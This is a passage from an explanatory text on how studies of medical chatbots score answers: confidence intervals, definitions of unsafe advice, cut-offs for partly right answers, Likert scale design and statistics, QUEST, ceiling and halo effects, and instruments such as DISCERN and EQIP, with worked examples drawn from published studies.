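Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer questions.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Centre of the interval | Margin | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 83.6% | 13.7 points | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 89.2% | 4.2 points | 85% to 93% |

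A model that scores 90% on 20 questions could really be right only 70% of the time, which is the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval. With 200 questions, the interval would be about a third as wide. The Wilson interval is also useful for perfect scores. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, while the simpler normal approximation gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

In Gebrael and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 95.7%, with a Wilson interval of about 79% to 99%, so it might miss as many as one in five patients who need admission. The interval for specificity was about 9% to 34%.

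These intervals assume that the answers are independent, which is often untrue. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of 64 emergency answers (52%). Treating the 64 answers as independent would give an interval of about 40% to 63%, but they came from only four vignettes about two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The study also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no such errors in 128 answers. Combining the two sets would lower the error rate to 17%, well below the interval, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

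### Safe or unsafe

A yes-or-no judgement suits safety because an average can hide a few dangerous answers. In the respiratory study, raters scored safety from 0 to 3, and all three models had a median of 3, the best possible score. The raters also checked each answer for major safety errors and found them in 3.3% of ChatGPT's answers, 6.0% of Gemini's and 10.0% of Grok's.

The percentage of answers judged unsafe depends on the definition of unsafe. The respiratory researchers counted only errors that could change a patient's behaviour and increase the risk of serious harm. Miao and colleagues used a broader definition that included statements that might delay care or lead patients to misunderstand the limits of chatbot advice. They classed 31 of 305 answers (10.2%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and graded the concerns as minor in 11, moderate in 16 and major in 4. Counting only the major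 concerns would have lowered the rate to 1.3%.

Different definitions may also explain why results vary between studies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools recommended too little care in 2% to 17.2% of cases. It suggests that the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harm.

When several raters judge each answer, the result also depends on how researchers combine their verdicts. Shi and colleagues used the majority verdict of five raters, so an answer that two of them considered unsafe would have counted as safe. Miao and colleagues had five raters discuss each disagreement until they all agreed. Researchers who most want to avoid missing a danger could count an answer as unsafe if even one rater objects, though this would produce more false alarms.

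Because unsafe answers are fairly rare, small studies can seldom show that one chatbot is safer than another. Shi and colleagues found 2 unsafe answers out of 44 from ChatGPT and 6 out of 44 from Doubao, and the differences among the five chatbots were not significant (p = 0.448). Miao and colleagues' 95% intervals for the rate of unsafe answers were 2.6% to 15.7% for ChatGPT and 8.0% to 25.7% for Doubao. Researchers would need more than 400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 10%.

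In both studies, the same answers differed significantly on a five-point accuracy scale. One reason may be that most answers provide some information on a graded scale, while a safety flag separates chatbots only on questions where their verdicts differ. But accuracy and safety are different qualities, so the comparison can't show how much of the contrast comes from the type of scoring.

### Partly right answers

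Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't show how good or bad they are. An answer that gives the wrong year for a drug's approval and one that recommends ten times the correct dose may both count as incorrect. Omissions can also go unrecorded. If a parent asks about a child's fever, a chatbot could give the right dose of paracetamol without mentioning the symptoms that require urgent care. Every statement would be true, so a rater who checks only for errors would mark the answer correct.

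Partly right answers also have to go into one class or the other, and the cut-off can change the result dramatically. In the respiratory study, raters scored accuracy from 0 to 4, and the paper gives the number of answers at each score. It is therefore possible to see what would happen if the same scores were turned into right and wrong at different points:

| Lowest score that counts as correct | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
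|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (fully accurate and complete) | 64.7% | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| 3 (minor omissions) | 90.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 (partly correct) | 97.3% | 94.7% | 92.7% |

The order of the models stays the same, but ChatGPT's lead over Grok shrinks from about 17 points to 5. A paper could report that ChatGPT answered 65% or 97% of the questions correctly from the same ratings, depending on the cutoff. The study's main measure was whether an answer was "clinically acceptable", which required a score of at least 3 and meeting several safety conditions. ChatGPT's answers met this standard for 88.0% of questions.

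Accepting more than one level of urgency similarly raises the share of answers counted as right. ChatGPT's recommendation exactly matched the panel's level for 77.3% of the respiratory questions, and 88.7% were right when other acceptable levels also counted. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the corresponding figures for ChatGPT were 63.3% and 80.0%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, as long as the researchers choose the acceptable levels in advance.

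Some answers don't fit any of the classes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how prompt and reply formats affected results, using Ramaswamy and colleagues' four emergency vignettes. When models had to answer the original prompts with a letter for one of the four levels, they recommended too little care in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages but still required a letter, the figure was 21%. When they allowed free-text replies to the same messages, it was 50%.

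All the free-text answers that counted as errors advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level for that, so the graders, also language models, put these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours". Counting them as emergency advice would have reduced the error rate from 50% to zero. That might be too generous, because a patient told to see a doctor today could wait until the afternoon instead of going straight to the emergency department. The five-level scale in the respiratory study has a separate level for same-day care, so such advice would count as one level too low.

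Models can also do better in free text than on multiple choice. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each of five models for advice 25 times in free text and 25 times as a choice of letters. All five recommended emergency care every time in free text. When they had to choose a letter, the two Claude models still did so every time, but GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option only 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The researchers caution that each format produced new answers, so they can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how it was scored.

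## Rating answers on Likert scales

A five-point scale lets a rater record that an answer is mostly right, which a choice between right and wrong does not. In *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA*, Bolton, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had physicians use five-point scales to score four language models small enough to run on a phone or tablet. Google's researchers had scored Med-PaLM mostly with yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained any evidence of a given fault. Bolton and colleagues rejected that format because a "yes" could mean one small slip or an answer full of errors.

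Graded scales also suit qualities that have no answer key, such as empathy. Tam and colleagues give an example of a yes-or-no item in which raters decide whether an answer shows humanlike empathy or is neutral. On that item, a stock phrase of sympathy would get the same rating as a reply that addresses the patient's fears.

### Likert's questionnaire and the single rating

In 1932, Rensis Likert published a method for measuring people's attitudes. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, an early critique by Ferguson, describes how it worked. People read a list of statements on a subject such as war and marked each one "strongly approve", "approve", "undecided", "disapprove" or "strongly disapprove". Each reply earned 1 to 5 points, and a person's score was the total for all the statements. A Likert scale in this original sense is the whole questionnaire.

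In most chatbot studies, the "Likert scale" is a single item, such as accuracy rated from 1 to 5. One careless reply makes little difference to the total of twenty statements, but a careless single rating has no other replies to offset it. The distances between the points also matter more on a single item. Likert first calculated a value for each reply from the distribution of a group's replies, then tried the plain numbers 1 to 5. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.99, which supports using the plain numbers for totals but doesn't show that the steps on a single item are equal.

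*Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (2026) stays closer to Likert's format. It uses nine statements, such as "The response is accurate", but only one for most qualities. One statement describes the response as both reliable and based on credible medical and scientific sources. A rater who finds an answer reliable but can't tell what it is based on has no good way to score that statement.

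### How researchers build a scale

To build a scale, researchers choose a quality to rate and the number of points, then describe the points and instruct the raters. Carl and colleagues found Likert scales in 20 of the 34 cancer studies they reviewed. Eight studies used 5 points, seven used 4 and three used 10. Five points were also the most common choice in the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, but some researchers used 3, 4, 6, 10 or 12.

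More points on a scale let raters make finer distinctions, and Ferguson notes that they make the scale more reliable up to a limit. Beyond that, raters struggle to tell neighbouring points apart. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* gives the difference between a 5 and a 6 on a long scale as an example. It also warns that raters are tempted to choose the middle point when a scale has an odd number of them. An even number forces them to lean one way when they think an answer is exactly average.

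The wording of the points matters at least as much as their number. These are two five-point scales for similar qualities, one from Bolton and colleagues and one from Pujol, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Four general‐purpose large language models*, a study of questions about knee replacement:

| Score | Freedom from error (Bolton) | Accuracy (Pujol) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No medical errors | Extremely good |
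| 4 | One error | No description |
| 3 | Two errors | No description |
| 2 | Three errors | No description |
| 1 | Four or more errors | Extremely bad |

Two raters who find the same errors will give the same score on the first scale, and readers know what a 3 means. On the second scale, two surgeons with the same opinion of an answer may give it different scores, such as 4 and 5. The surgeons in Pujol and colleagues' study agreed on the criteria before they started, but readers can't see those criteria.

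Counting errors also has drawbacks, because a wrong date and a fatal dose each count as one error, and a long answer has more room for errors than a short one. Bolton and colleagues therefore had physicians rate the extent of possible harm separately, from none to death or life-threatening injury. Another of their scales is less successful because they define "appropriate" as free of extraneous content. The descriptions of the scale's points are instead about whether the model interpreted the question properly and stated its assumptions, so a rater could reasonably score either.

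Many scales fall between these two. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*, a study of coeliac disease, Bertin, Branchi and colleagues (2025) described only points 1 (serious inaccuracies), 3 (mostly accurate with minor errors) and 5 (completely accurate) of their accuracy scale. *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026), on headache, describes all five points. On its scale for diagnostic accuracy, a 3 means about equally accurate and inaccurate, and a 4 means more than 75% accurate. An answer that is 65% accurate fits neither, and the scale includes no method for calculating the percentage.

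Even the direction of the scale varies. In one prostate cancer study in Carl and colleagues' review, 1 meant completely correct and 4 completely incorrect, whereas 5 was the best score in a study of several urological cancers. To compare such studies, one has to reverse one of the scales and then adjust for their different lengths, because a 3 is two thirds of the way up a four-point scale but halfway up a five-point one.

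Raters also need instructions. Yang and colleagues recommend giving them an example answer for each point on the scale and letting them practise before scoring begins. In Bolton and colleagues' study, the physicians discussed some of the questions and agreed on common standards. Tam and colleagues could not tell from most papers whether raters had received adequate training.

### Which qualities they rate

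Yang and colleagues sorted the qualities that raters scored into six groups. The study counts below are the number of references they list for each group, and most studies appear in more than one group.

| Quality | What researchers meant by it | Studies (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, agreement with guidelines, current knowledge or credible sources | 56 |
| Relevance | A reply that fits the question or the user's situation, or that the user can act on | 38 |
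| Completeness | All the essential points, enough information or enough detail | 37 |
| Clarity | Easy to understand or well organised | 27 |
| Safety | Little risk of harm or confusion, or suitable warnings | 18 |
| Consistency | The same answer on repeated runs, or no contradictions within an answer | 13 |

Only about a quarter of the studies assessed safety, and just one examined whether answers included suitable warnings. The labels are also unreliable. Yang and colleagues had to class "usefulness" as relevance in some studies and as completeness or clarity in others, depending on how the researchers defined it. Five studies gave no definitions. Labels are similarly unreliable in the cancer studies, which used 26 terms for correctness.

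Tam and colleagues tried to standardize this with QUEST, a framework they derived from their review. It groups 17 dimensions under five principles whose initials spell its name.

| Principle | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency (how up to date the answer is), comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding of the question, logical reasoning |
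| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness (recognising its own limits), fabrication or plagiarism |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction |

Researchers who follow QUEST first decide what the model is for and choose the dimensions that matter for that use. They then define every option on each scale, train the raters and have them score a first batch. If the raters disagree too much, the researchers revise the guidelines and repeat the process. The final score for each dimension is the mean or median of the ratings. QUEST also allows two-option ratings. In a worked example about summarising emergency department notes, Tam and colleagues have raters record bias as present or absent.

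The framework is a useful checklist, but its dimensions overlap. Accuracy means that an answer is factually correct, and agreement means that it fits established facts and theories, so one error can lower an answer's score on both. Trust is confidence that the model will be accurate, fair and safe, which covers much of the rest of the list. Tam and colleagues also recommend scoring at least 130 answers for clinical decision support and 100 for patient education. They based these numbers on the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, not on a calculation of how many answers a reliable result requires.

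### QUEST in a study of knee replacement

Pujol and colleagues randomly selected 20 of 29 questions that an international meeting of joint replacement experts had answered with at least moderate evidence. They put the questions to four chatbots in September 2025. Three knee surgeons scored all 80 answers on 13 of the 17 QUEST dimensions, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer.

Pujol and colleagues left out consistency, empathy, self-awareness and fabrication. They asked each question only once, so they could not judge consistency, and empathy matters little in an answer meant for surgeons. Leaving out fabrication is harder to justify, since they themselves warn that chatbots can invent citations.

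The researchers averaged the surgeons' ratings for each dimension, then the 13 dimension scores for each answer, and finally the 20 answer scores for each chatbot. The surgeons also chose the best of the four answers to each question. The table shows the four dimensions on which the chatbots differed significantly, two on which they all had perfect scores, and the overall results.

| | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4 | ChatGPT-5 | Grok 4 |
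|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.58 | 4.33 | 4.28 | 4.15 |
| Currency | 3.98 | 4.23 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.87 | 4.62 | 4.70 | 4.57 |
| Trust | 4.52 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.18 |
| Understanding | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Bias | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean of all 13 | 4.77 | 4.72 | 4.70 | 4.62 |
| Chosen as best | 22.9% | 46.7% | 25.4% | 7.5% |

Gemini had the highest mean rating, but the surgeons chose Claude's answers about twice as often as Gemini's. (The printed percentages add up to 102.5%, so at least one is slightly wrong.) The surgeons may have cared most about currency, where Claude led, or about something that wasn't among the 13 dimensions. Their choices are also weak evidence, because all three picked the same answer for only one of the 20 questions, which is about what would be expected if each had picked at random.

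### What a mean assumes

The points on a rating scale are in order, but the distances between them are unknown. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the Mohs hardness scale as a common example. Its numbers from 1 to 10 show which minerals a substance can scratch, but equal steps don't represent equal differences in hardness.

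Researchers who average Likert ratings treat the steps between points as equal. Improving an answer from 1 to 2 then counts as much as improving another from 4 to 5, although the first change may remove a dangerous error and the second may only add a helpful detail.

Suppose two chatbots each answer five questions. Chatbot A's answers all score 4, and chatbot B's score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1.

| Summary | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
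|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |
| Share rated 4 or more | 100% | 80% |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 |

If A scores 4 on all five answers, and B scores 5 on four and 1 on the other, B has the higher mean (4.2 against 4), although its answer rated 1 may be dangerous. Taking the mean assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so the drop from 4 to 1 counts as three times the rise from 4 to 5, and B's four rises outweigh its one drop. If the drop were really more than four times as large as the rise, A would have the higher mean.

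Researchers often recommend the median, the middle score, because it doesn't depend on the distances between points. Here it makes the problem worse, since B's bad answer doesn't affect it at all. A has the higher share of answers rated 4 or more, but this comparison depends on the cut-off. If only a 5 counted as good enough, A would score 0% and B 80%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many answers received each score in a small table, so readers can see the bad answers.

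In the coeliac disease study, as in the respiratory one, some answers were bad even though typical scores were high. Six specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 20 questions, and the median accuracy score was 4.5 for Gemini and 4.0 for ChatGPT and Claude. Bertin and colleagues also asked the specialists whether each answer contained misinformation, and they said yes in 13.3% of ratings for Gemini, 23.3% for ChatGPT and 24.2% for Claude.

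### Comparing models without assuming equal steps

Rank tests use the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The Mann–Whitney test compares two separate sets of answers by checking how often an answer from one set outscores an answer from the other. The Friedman test, which Ünyılmaz used in the Ewing sarcoma study, suits studies in which every model answers the same questions.

Bolton and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test even though their four models had answered the same questions. The test ignores that pairing, so differences in difficulty between questions can obscure a difference between models. Pujol and colleagues used the Friedman test, then compared pairs of models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as did Bertin and colleagues. The Wilcoxon test makes some use of the distances between scores, because it ranks the differences between paired scores and treats any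 two-point difference as larger than any one-point difference.

Rank tests don't solve the problem of the dangerous answer either. If each of chatbot A's answers is compared with each of B's, B's is better in 20 of the 25 pairs, so a rank test would favour B, as the mean does.

Ordinal regression gives more information than a rank test because it estimates how much better one model is. The most common form is the proportional odds model:

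log(P(score ≥ k) / P(score < k)) = aₖ + b

Here k is a point on the scale and P is a probability. Each aₖ is estimated separately, so the steps between points don't have to be equal. For the baseline model, b is 0. For another model, b measures how much better or worse it is than the baseline. Suppose the baseline model scores at least 4 on 80% of questions and 5 on 30%. If a second model has twice the odds of reaching any given score, it will score at least 4 on about 89% of questions and 5 on about 46%.

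Researchers can add terms to an ordinal regression for each question and each rater, so that a hard question or a strict rater doesn't distort the comparison. The Kenyan study of nurses' vignettes used ordinal regression, but it isn't among the eleven most common statistical methods that Tam and colleagues list. The method assumes that the better model has the same advantage at every point on the scale. The ratings of chatbots A and B would violate that assumption badly, since B is more likely than A to score 5 but also more likely to score 1.

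Researchers disagree about whether Likert ratings should be analyzed using means. *Talking body*, a study of how people perceive humanlike computer characters, quotes a claim that researchers can use standard tests of means on Likert data "with no fear of 'coming to the wrong conclusion'". In *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, Mircioiu and Atkinson (2017) applied parametric and non-parametric tests to European pharmacists' ratings of professional skills. With more than 15 responses, the two kinds of test almost always agreed on whether groups differed significantly. However, *Development of the SWB-HL*, a paper on a well-being questionnaire, cites Liddell and Kruschke, who found that treating ratings as ordinal can give considerably different averages.

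The choice of test probably matters less for chatbot studies than this long dispute suggests. Both kinds of test mainly detect whether one model's answers are generally better than another's, so either can miss a single bad answer that a family might receive.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when most scores are at or near the top of a scale, leaving raters little room to show that one good answer is better than another. In the knee study, the four overall means were within 0.15 points of one another. Pujol and colleagues acknowledge a possible ceiling effect and consider the differences unlikely to matter, although some were statistically significant.

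High scores are common in other studies too. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) reports Likert scores for ChatGPT between 3.87 and 4.9 out of 5. In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, the thyroid cancer study, all five models had median scores between 4.0 and 4.6. The researchers point out that such closely grouped scores make it harder to tell the models apart and lower a common measure of agreement between raters.

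A ceiling effect may occur because all the answers are excellent or because the questions gave the models little chance to fail. In Bolton and colleagues' study, all four models, including the two weakest, averaged more than 4.9 for freedom from bias but between 3.7 and 4.2 for completeness. A question about a drug's side effects seldom gives a model a chance to show bias.

Instructions to the model can also raise scores. Pujol and colleagues told the chatbots that the main goals were correctness, completeness, clarity, logic and safety, which closely match several of the dimensions the surgeons then scored. All four chatbots received the same instructions, so this didn't obviously favour any one of them.

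Researchers can leave room for better answers to score higher by asking harder questions or defining the top rating more strictly. They can also have raters choose between two answers, since a rater who would give both a 5 may still prefer one. These methods matter more as models improve. If a chatbot already averages 4.9 out of 5, its successor can gain at most 0.1 points, however much better it is.

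### When good writing raises the accuracy score

A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others. A fluent, well-organised answer may seem more accurate than a clumsy one with the same facts. *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs* (2026) acknowledges that its surgeons' ratings measured how adequate the answers seemed.

Correlations between scores are consistent with a halo effect but can't prove one. In the knee study, accuracy correlated with trust (0.46) and usefulness (0.47). Surgeons may have scored answers they liked generously on all three scales, but accurate answers also deserve more trust and are usually more useful.

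In their coeliac disease study, Bertin and colleagues compared accuracy ratings with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, and found almost no relationship (correlation 0.16, p = 0.23). Easy wording therefore didn't noticeably raise the accuracy scores, but a confident tone or neat layout might have, since the formula doesn't measure either.

On the questions about diet, however, the dietitians gave ChatGPT's answers lower scores than the gastroenterologists did for accuracy (3.1 against 4.2) and clarity (3.3 against 4.5). They may have found the writing less clear because they noticed errors in the advice. Advice without practical details may also really have been less clear to people who help patients follow a diet every day.

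A direct test of whether writing style affects accuracy ratings would have different raters score two versions of each answer, one well written and one plain, with identical facts. If the well-written version received higher marks for accuracy, style would be the likely cause. Researchers can limit this effect by having one group of raters check the facts against a reference answer while another scores clarity and empathy.

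### Averages of unlike qualities

Pujol and colleagues' overall score gives each of the 13 dimensions equal weight, so accuracy alone has little effect on it. An answer that scored 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would average 4.69, higher than Grok's overall mean, though surgeons would probably also mark such an answer down for trust and harm.

The choice of dimensions can also change the ranking. Gemini has the highest average across all 13 dimensions but ties with Claude at 4.28 when the average includes only accuracy and currency. Dimensions on which every chatbot scores 5 raise all the averages and shrink the differences between them. Researchers could give more weight to the dimensions that matter most, but they would need to explain the weights and set them before seeing the results.

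Reporting each quality separately is usually better, but testing each one raises the chance of a false positive. With 13 independent tests at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 49% if the models are equally good. Pujol and colleagues corrected for multiple tests when they compared pairs of chatbots on the overall score, but they report no correction across the 13 dimensions. A simple correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004. The differences in currency, comprehensiveness and trust would remain significant, but the difference in accuracy (p = 0.01) would not.

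Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming one main quality before they collect the scores and treating the others as secondary. *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling* (2026), which compared two models' advice on heart bypass surgery, did not name one in advance and warns that this limits what readers can conclude from its p-values.

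## Standardised instruments for health information

Researchers can score answers with a published instrument instead of writing their own scale, but few early studies did. Carl and colleagues found validated tools in only 5 of 34 cancer studies. Two of the five used both DISCERN and PEMAT, and the other three used EQIP, AIPI and SERVQUAL, a customer service questionnaire. This count excludes two studies that used the Global Quality Score and several that used only a readability formula. In a later review of AI in cancer patient education, Leong and Ormsby (2025) found that more than half of the studies used custom scales.

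### What validation covers

Researchers validate an instrument by collecting evidence that its scores measure what they are meant to measure. They check its reliability, including whether different raters give the same text similar scores and whether one rater scores it similarly a week later. To check its validity, they may test whether the scores agree with an accepted measure of the same thing, or whether good texts score higher than poor ones.

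Validation evidence covers the kind of text and the kind of user in the validation study. A questionnaire that works well when patients judge leaflets may work badly when surgeons judge an 80-word chatbot answer. Removing items, changing the scale or translating the questionnaire can also make the original evidence irrelevant. Papers often call an instrument "validated" without specifying the texts and users it was validated for.

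| Instrument | Scoring | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 16 items from 1 to 5, total 16 to 80 | Written information about treatment choices |
| Global Quality Score | One rating from 1 to 5 | Online health information |
| EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) | 20 items (yes, partly or no), 0% to 100% | Written information for patients |
| PEMAT (Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool) | 26 items (agree or disagree), two percentages | Printed and audiovisual patient education |
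| JAMA benchmark criteria | 4 criteria, total 0 to 4 | Health websites |
| Flesch formulas | Calculated from words, sentences and syllables | English prose |
| AIPI (Artificial Intelligence Performance Instrument) | 9 items, total 0 to 20 | Chatbots' handling of clinical cases |
| QAMAI (Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence) | 6 items from 1 to 5, total 6 to 30 | Health information from chatbots |

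### DISCERN

Charnock and colleagues published DISCERN in 1999. A rater gives each item a score from 1 (not met) to 5 (fully met).

| Items | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Clear aims, whether the text achieves them, and relevance |
| 4–5 | Whether the sources and their dates are clear |
| 6 | Balance |
| 7 | Details of further help and information |
| 8 | Mention of uncertainty |
| 9–11 | How each treatment works, its benefits and its risks |
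| 12–13 | What happens without treatment, and effects on quality of life |
| 14–15 | Whether there is more than one option, and support for shared decisions |
| 16 | Overall quality |

These items suit a leaflet for a patient choosing a treatment, and DISCERN works best on chatbot text of that kind. Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, had ChatGPT write 60 complete guides to breast cancer surgery and reconstruction. Half were standard, and the prompt for the other half also asked for a sixth-grade reading level. Two reviewers scored the guides and 99 web pages on DISCERN's 80-point scale. The median scores were 55.5 for the web pages, 56.2 for the standard guides and 53.5 for the simplified ones, and the differences were not significant. Because the study used DISCERN rather than a scale of its own,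 readers can compare these scores with the many earlier DISCERN scores for websites.

Sriram and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT simplified its guides while maintaining content quality. DISCERN scores can support only part of that conclusion, because they don't measure whether statements are true. A guide that describes the benefits of an operation clearly but wrongly can still score 5 on item 10. If ChatGPT had introduced errors while simplifying, the DISCERN scores might not have changed.

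In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, Polat, Koncalıoğlu and colleagues (2026) evaluated answers to questions about patellofemoral pain, a common kind of pain at the front of the knee. They warn that their scores are not evidence of factual accuracy or clinical safety.

### How studies change DISCERN

#### Missing sources

Chatbot answers without references lose points on the items about sources. In *Assessment of Quality and Readability of Information Provided by ChatGPT*, Fahy, Oehme and colleagues (2024) put 33 questions about injuries to the knee's anterior cruciate ligament to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in September 2023. The answers scored well on relevance and shared decision-making but consistently poorly on the source items, 4 and 5.

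Some researchers therefore drop these items. For *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* (Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues, 2025), which concerns heart damage from cancer drugs, the researchers removed items 4, 5 and 7 because chatbots did not routinely provide references. They also replaced the overall rating with the average of the other 12 items. The four chatbots averaged 4.2 out of 5. If they had scored 1 on each of the three missing items, the average would have been about 3.6:

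(12 × 4.2 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 3.56

Removing the items makes sense when comparing chatbots that all lack references, but it is unfair when comparing chatbots with leaflets, which may cite their sources.

All four chatbots also received the lowest score for describing the risks of each treatment, a more serious gap that the average of 4.2 does not show. Stephenson-Moe and colleagues still conclude that chatbots produce high-quality materials.

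Fabi, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, made larger changes to DISCERN to assess advice to clinicians about lymphedema, a chronic swelling of the limbs. They dropped the two items on aims, added one on correct staging and one on agreement with the treatment, and had 67 clinicians score each item from 1 to 9. The modified instrument still had 16 items, but its scores can't be compared with ordinary DISCERN scores. The individual item scores are still informative, with relevance averaging 7.5, clarity about sources 3.2 and clarity about their dates 2.7.

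#### Short versions

Brief DISCERN is a six-item version of DISCERN scored out of 30, with 16 or more counting as good quality. Its developers compared it with the full DISCERN on 388 health websites. In *Addressing Commonly Asked Questions in Urogynecology*, Vurture, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) had seven specialists use it to rate ten answers from GPT-3.5. Two of the six items concern sources, so an answer without sources can score at most 22 (four 5s and two 1s). All seven specialists gave the answer about diet for painful bladder syndrome a 22, so it received full marks on the other four items.

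The six items that Vurture and colleagues list are the first six of the full DISCERN, and none is about treatment. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Source of Patient-Oriented Information on Gingival Recession* (2026) describes the original Brief DISCERN as having an item on quality of life, which is missing from the list in Vurture and colleagues. If that description is right, the test on 388 websites and the cut-off of 16 don't apply to Vurture and colleagues' version.

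#### One short answer at a time

Polat and colleagues kept all 16 items but applied them to each short answer separately. They gave each of four models 17 questions in a single prompt, split the replies into 68 answers and had four surgeons score them. The models' median scores ranged only from 53.5 to 55.25. GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the other three when the researchers averaged the surgeons' scores for each answer (p = 0.002 for the overall comparison). When they used the median instead, the models did not differ significantly (p = 0.381).

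The surgeons also did not always agree, even though they used a published instrument. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73 for GPT-5's answers but −0.30 for Grok's. Low values can partly result from similar answers, which give raters few real differences to agree on. Fahy and colleagues report higher values, 0.85 and 0.91, for their two models.

Dolu, Ay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management*, also scored short answers, on breast inflammation in nursing mothers. On 15 DISCERN items, the 15 answers averaged 27.4 out of 75, which the paper classes as "poor". A panel of five surgeons and trainees rated the same answers for length, clarity, accuracy, agreement with guidelines and safety, using a scale written for the study. The average was 22.7 out of 25, or "excellent". The abstract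 reports only the "excellent" rating.

The two scales measure different things. As in the study of primary aldosteronism, answers about treatment scored higher on DISCERN, averaging 31 against 23 for answers to general questions. The panel's own ratings hardly differed between types of question.

Raters who use DISCERN on such answers must decide how to score items that the question didn't call for. The seven items on treatment add 7 points to the total if each is scored 1, but 21 if each is scored 3. Neither Polat nor Dolu explains how raters scored such items, and differences in scoring may partly explain why short answers scored about 54 out of 80 in one study and 27 out of 75 in the other.

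*Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, on postpartum depression, defends using DISCERN for all 20 of its questions on the grounds that even answers about symptoms often included advice on when to seek help, and that using one instrument throughout allowed a comparison between models. The researchers use the scores only to compare models, which is reasonable as long as every model answers the same questions. Stephenson-Moe and colleagues instead combined each chatbot's ten answers into one document and scored that, because it is much closer to a leaflet than a single answer is.

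#### Quality bands

Many researchers convert the DISCERN total into a label, usually excellent for 63 or more, good for 51 to 62, fair for 39 to 50, poor for 27 to 38, and very poor for anything lower. These cut-offs divide a range of 15 to 75 almost equally, so they suit a version without the overall rating. Researchers also use them for the full version, which is scored out of 80. A text that scores 4 on every item therefore counts as good without the overall rating (60 out of 75) and excellent with it (64 out of 80).

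The labels vary in other ways:

- Kilkenny, Whealan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT on distal biceps*, used the 75-point version for 25 answers about repairing a torn biceps tendon. The mean of 44.3 is "good" in their abstract and "fair" in their results. By their own bands, it is fair.
- Fahy and colleagues set the limit for "excellent" at 70 out of 80. They describe GPT-4 as on the verge of it with 62.1, which is true of the usual limit but not of theirs.
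- *A centralized decision-making support consultation response for fertility preservation in breast cancer* calls a score of 51 to 62 "average".
- *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* gives bands that run from 16 to 75, which combines the minimum for 16 items with the maximum for 15.

A reader therefore needs the score itself and the number of items, and can usually ignore the label.

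### The Global Quality Score and EQIP

The Global Quality Score is a single rating of a whole text from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* describes it as covering completeness, content and organisation. It is quick to use and fits almost any text, including a short answer. But it is in effect one Likert rating with published labels, so two raters can give the same answer a 3 for different reasons.

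EQIP is more detailed. Its 20 items cover sources, scientific quality, language and practical value. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, a 2026 study of lung bruising, gives the scoring:

EQIP score = 100% × (yes + 0.5 × partly) / (20 − not applicable)

Text that scores above 75% counts as well written, 51% to 75% as good with minor issues, 26% to 50% as having serious problems, and anything lower as having severe problems.

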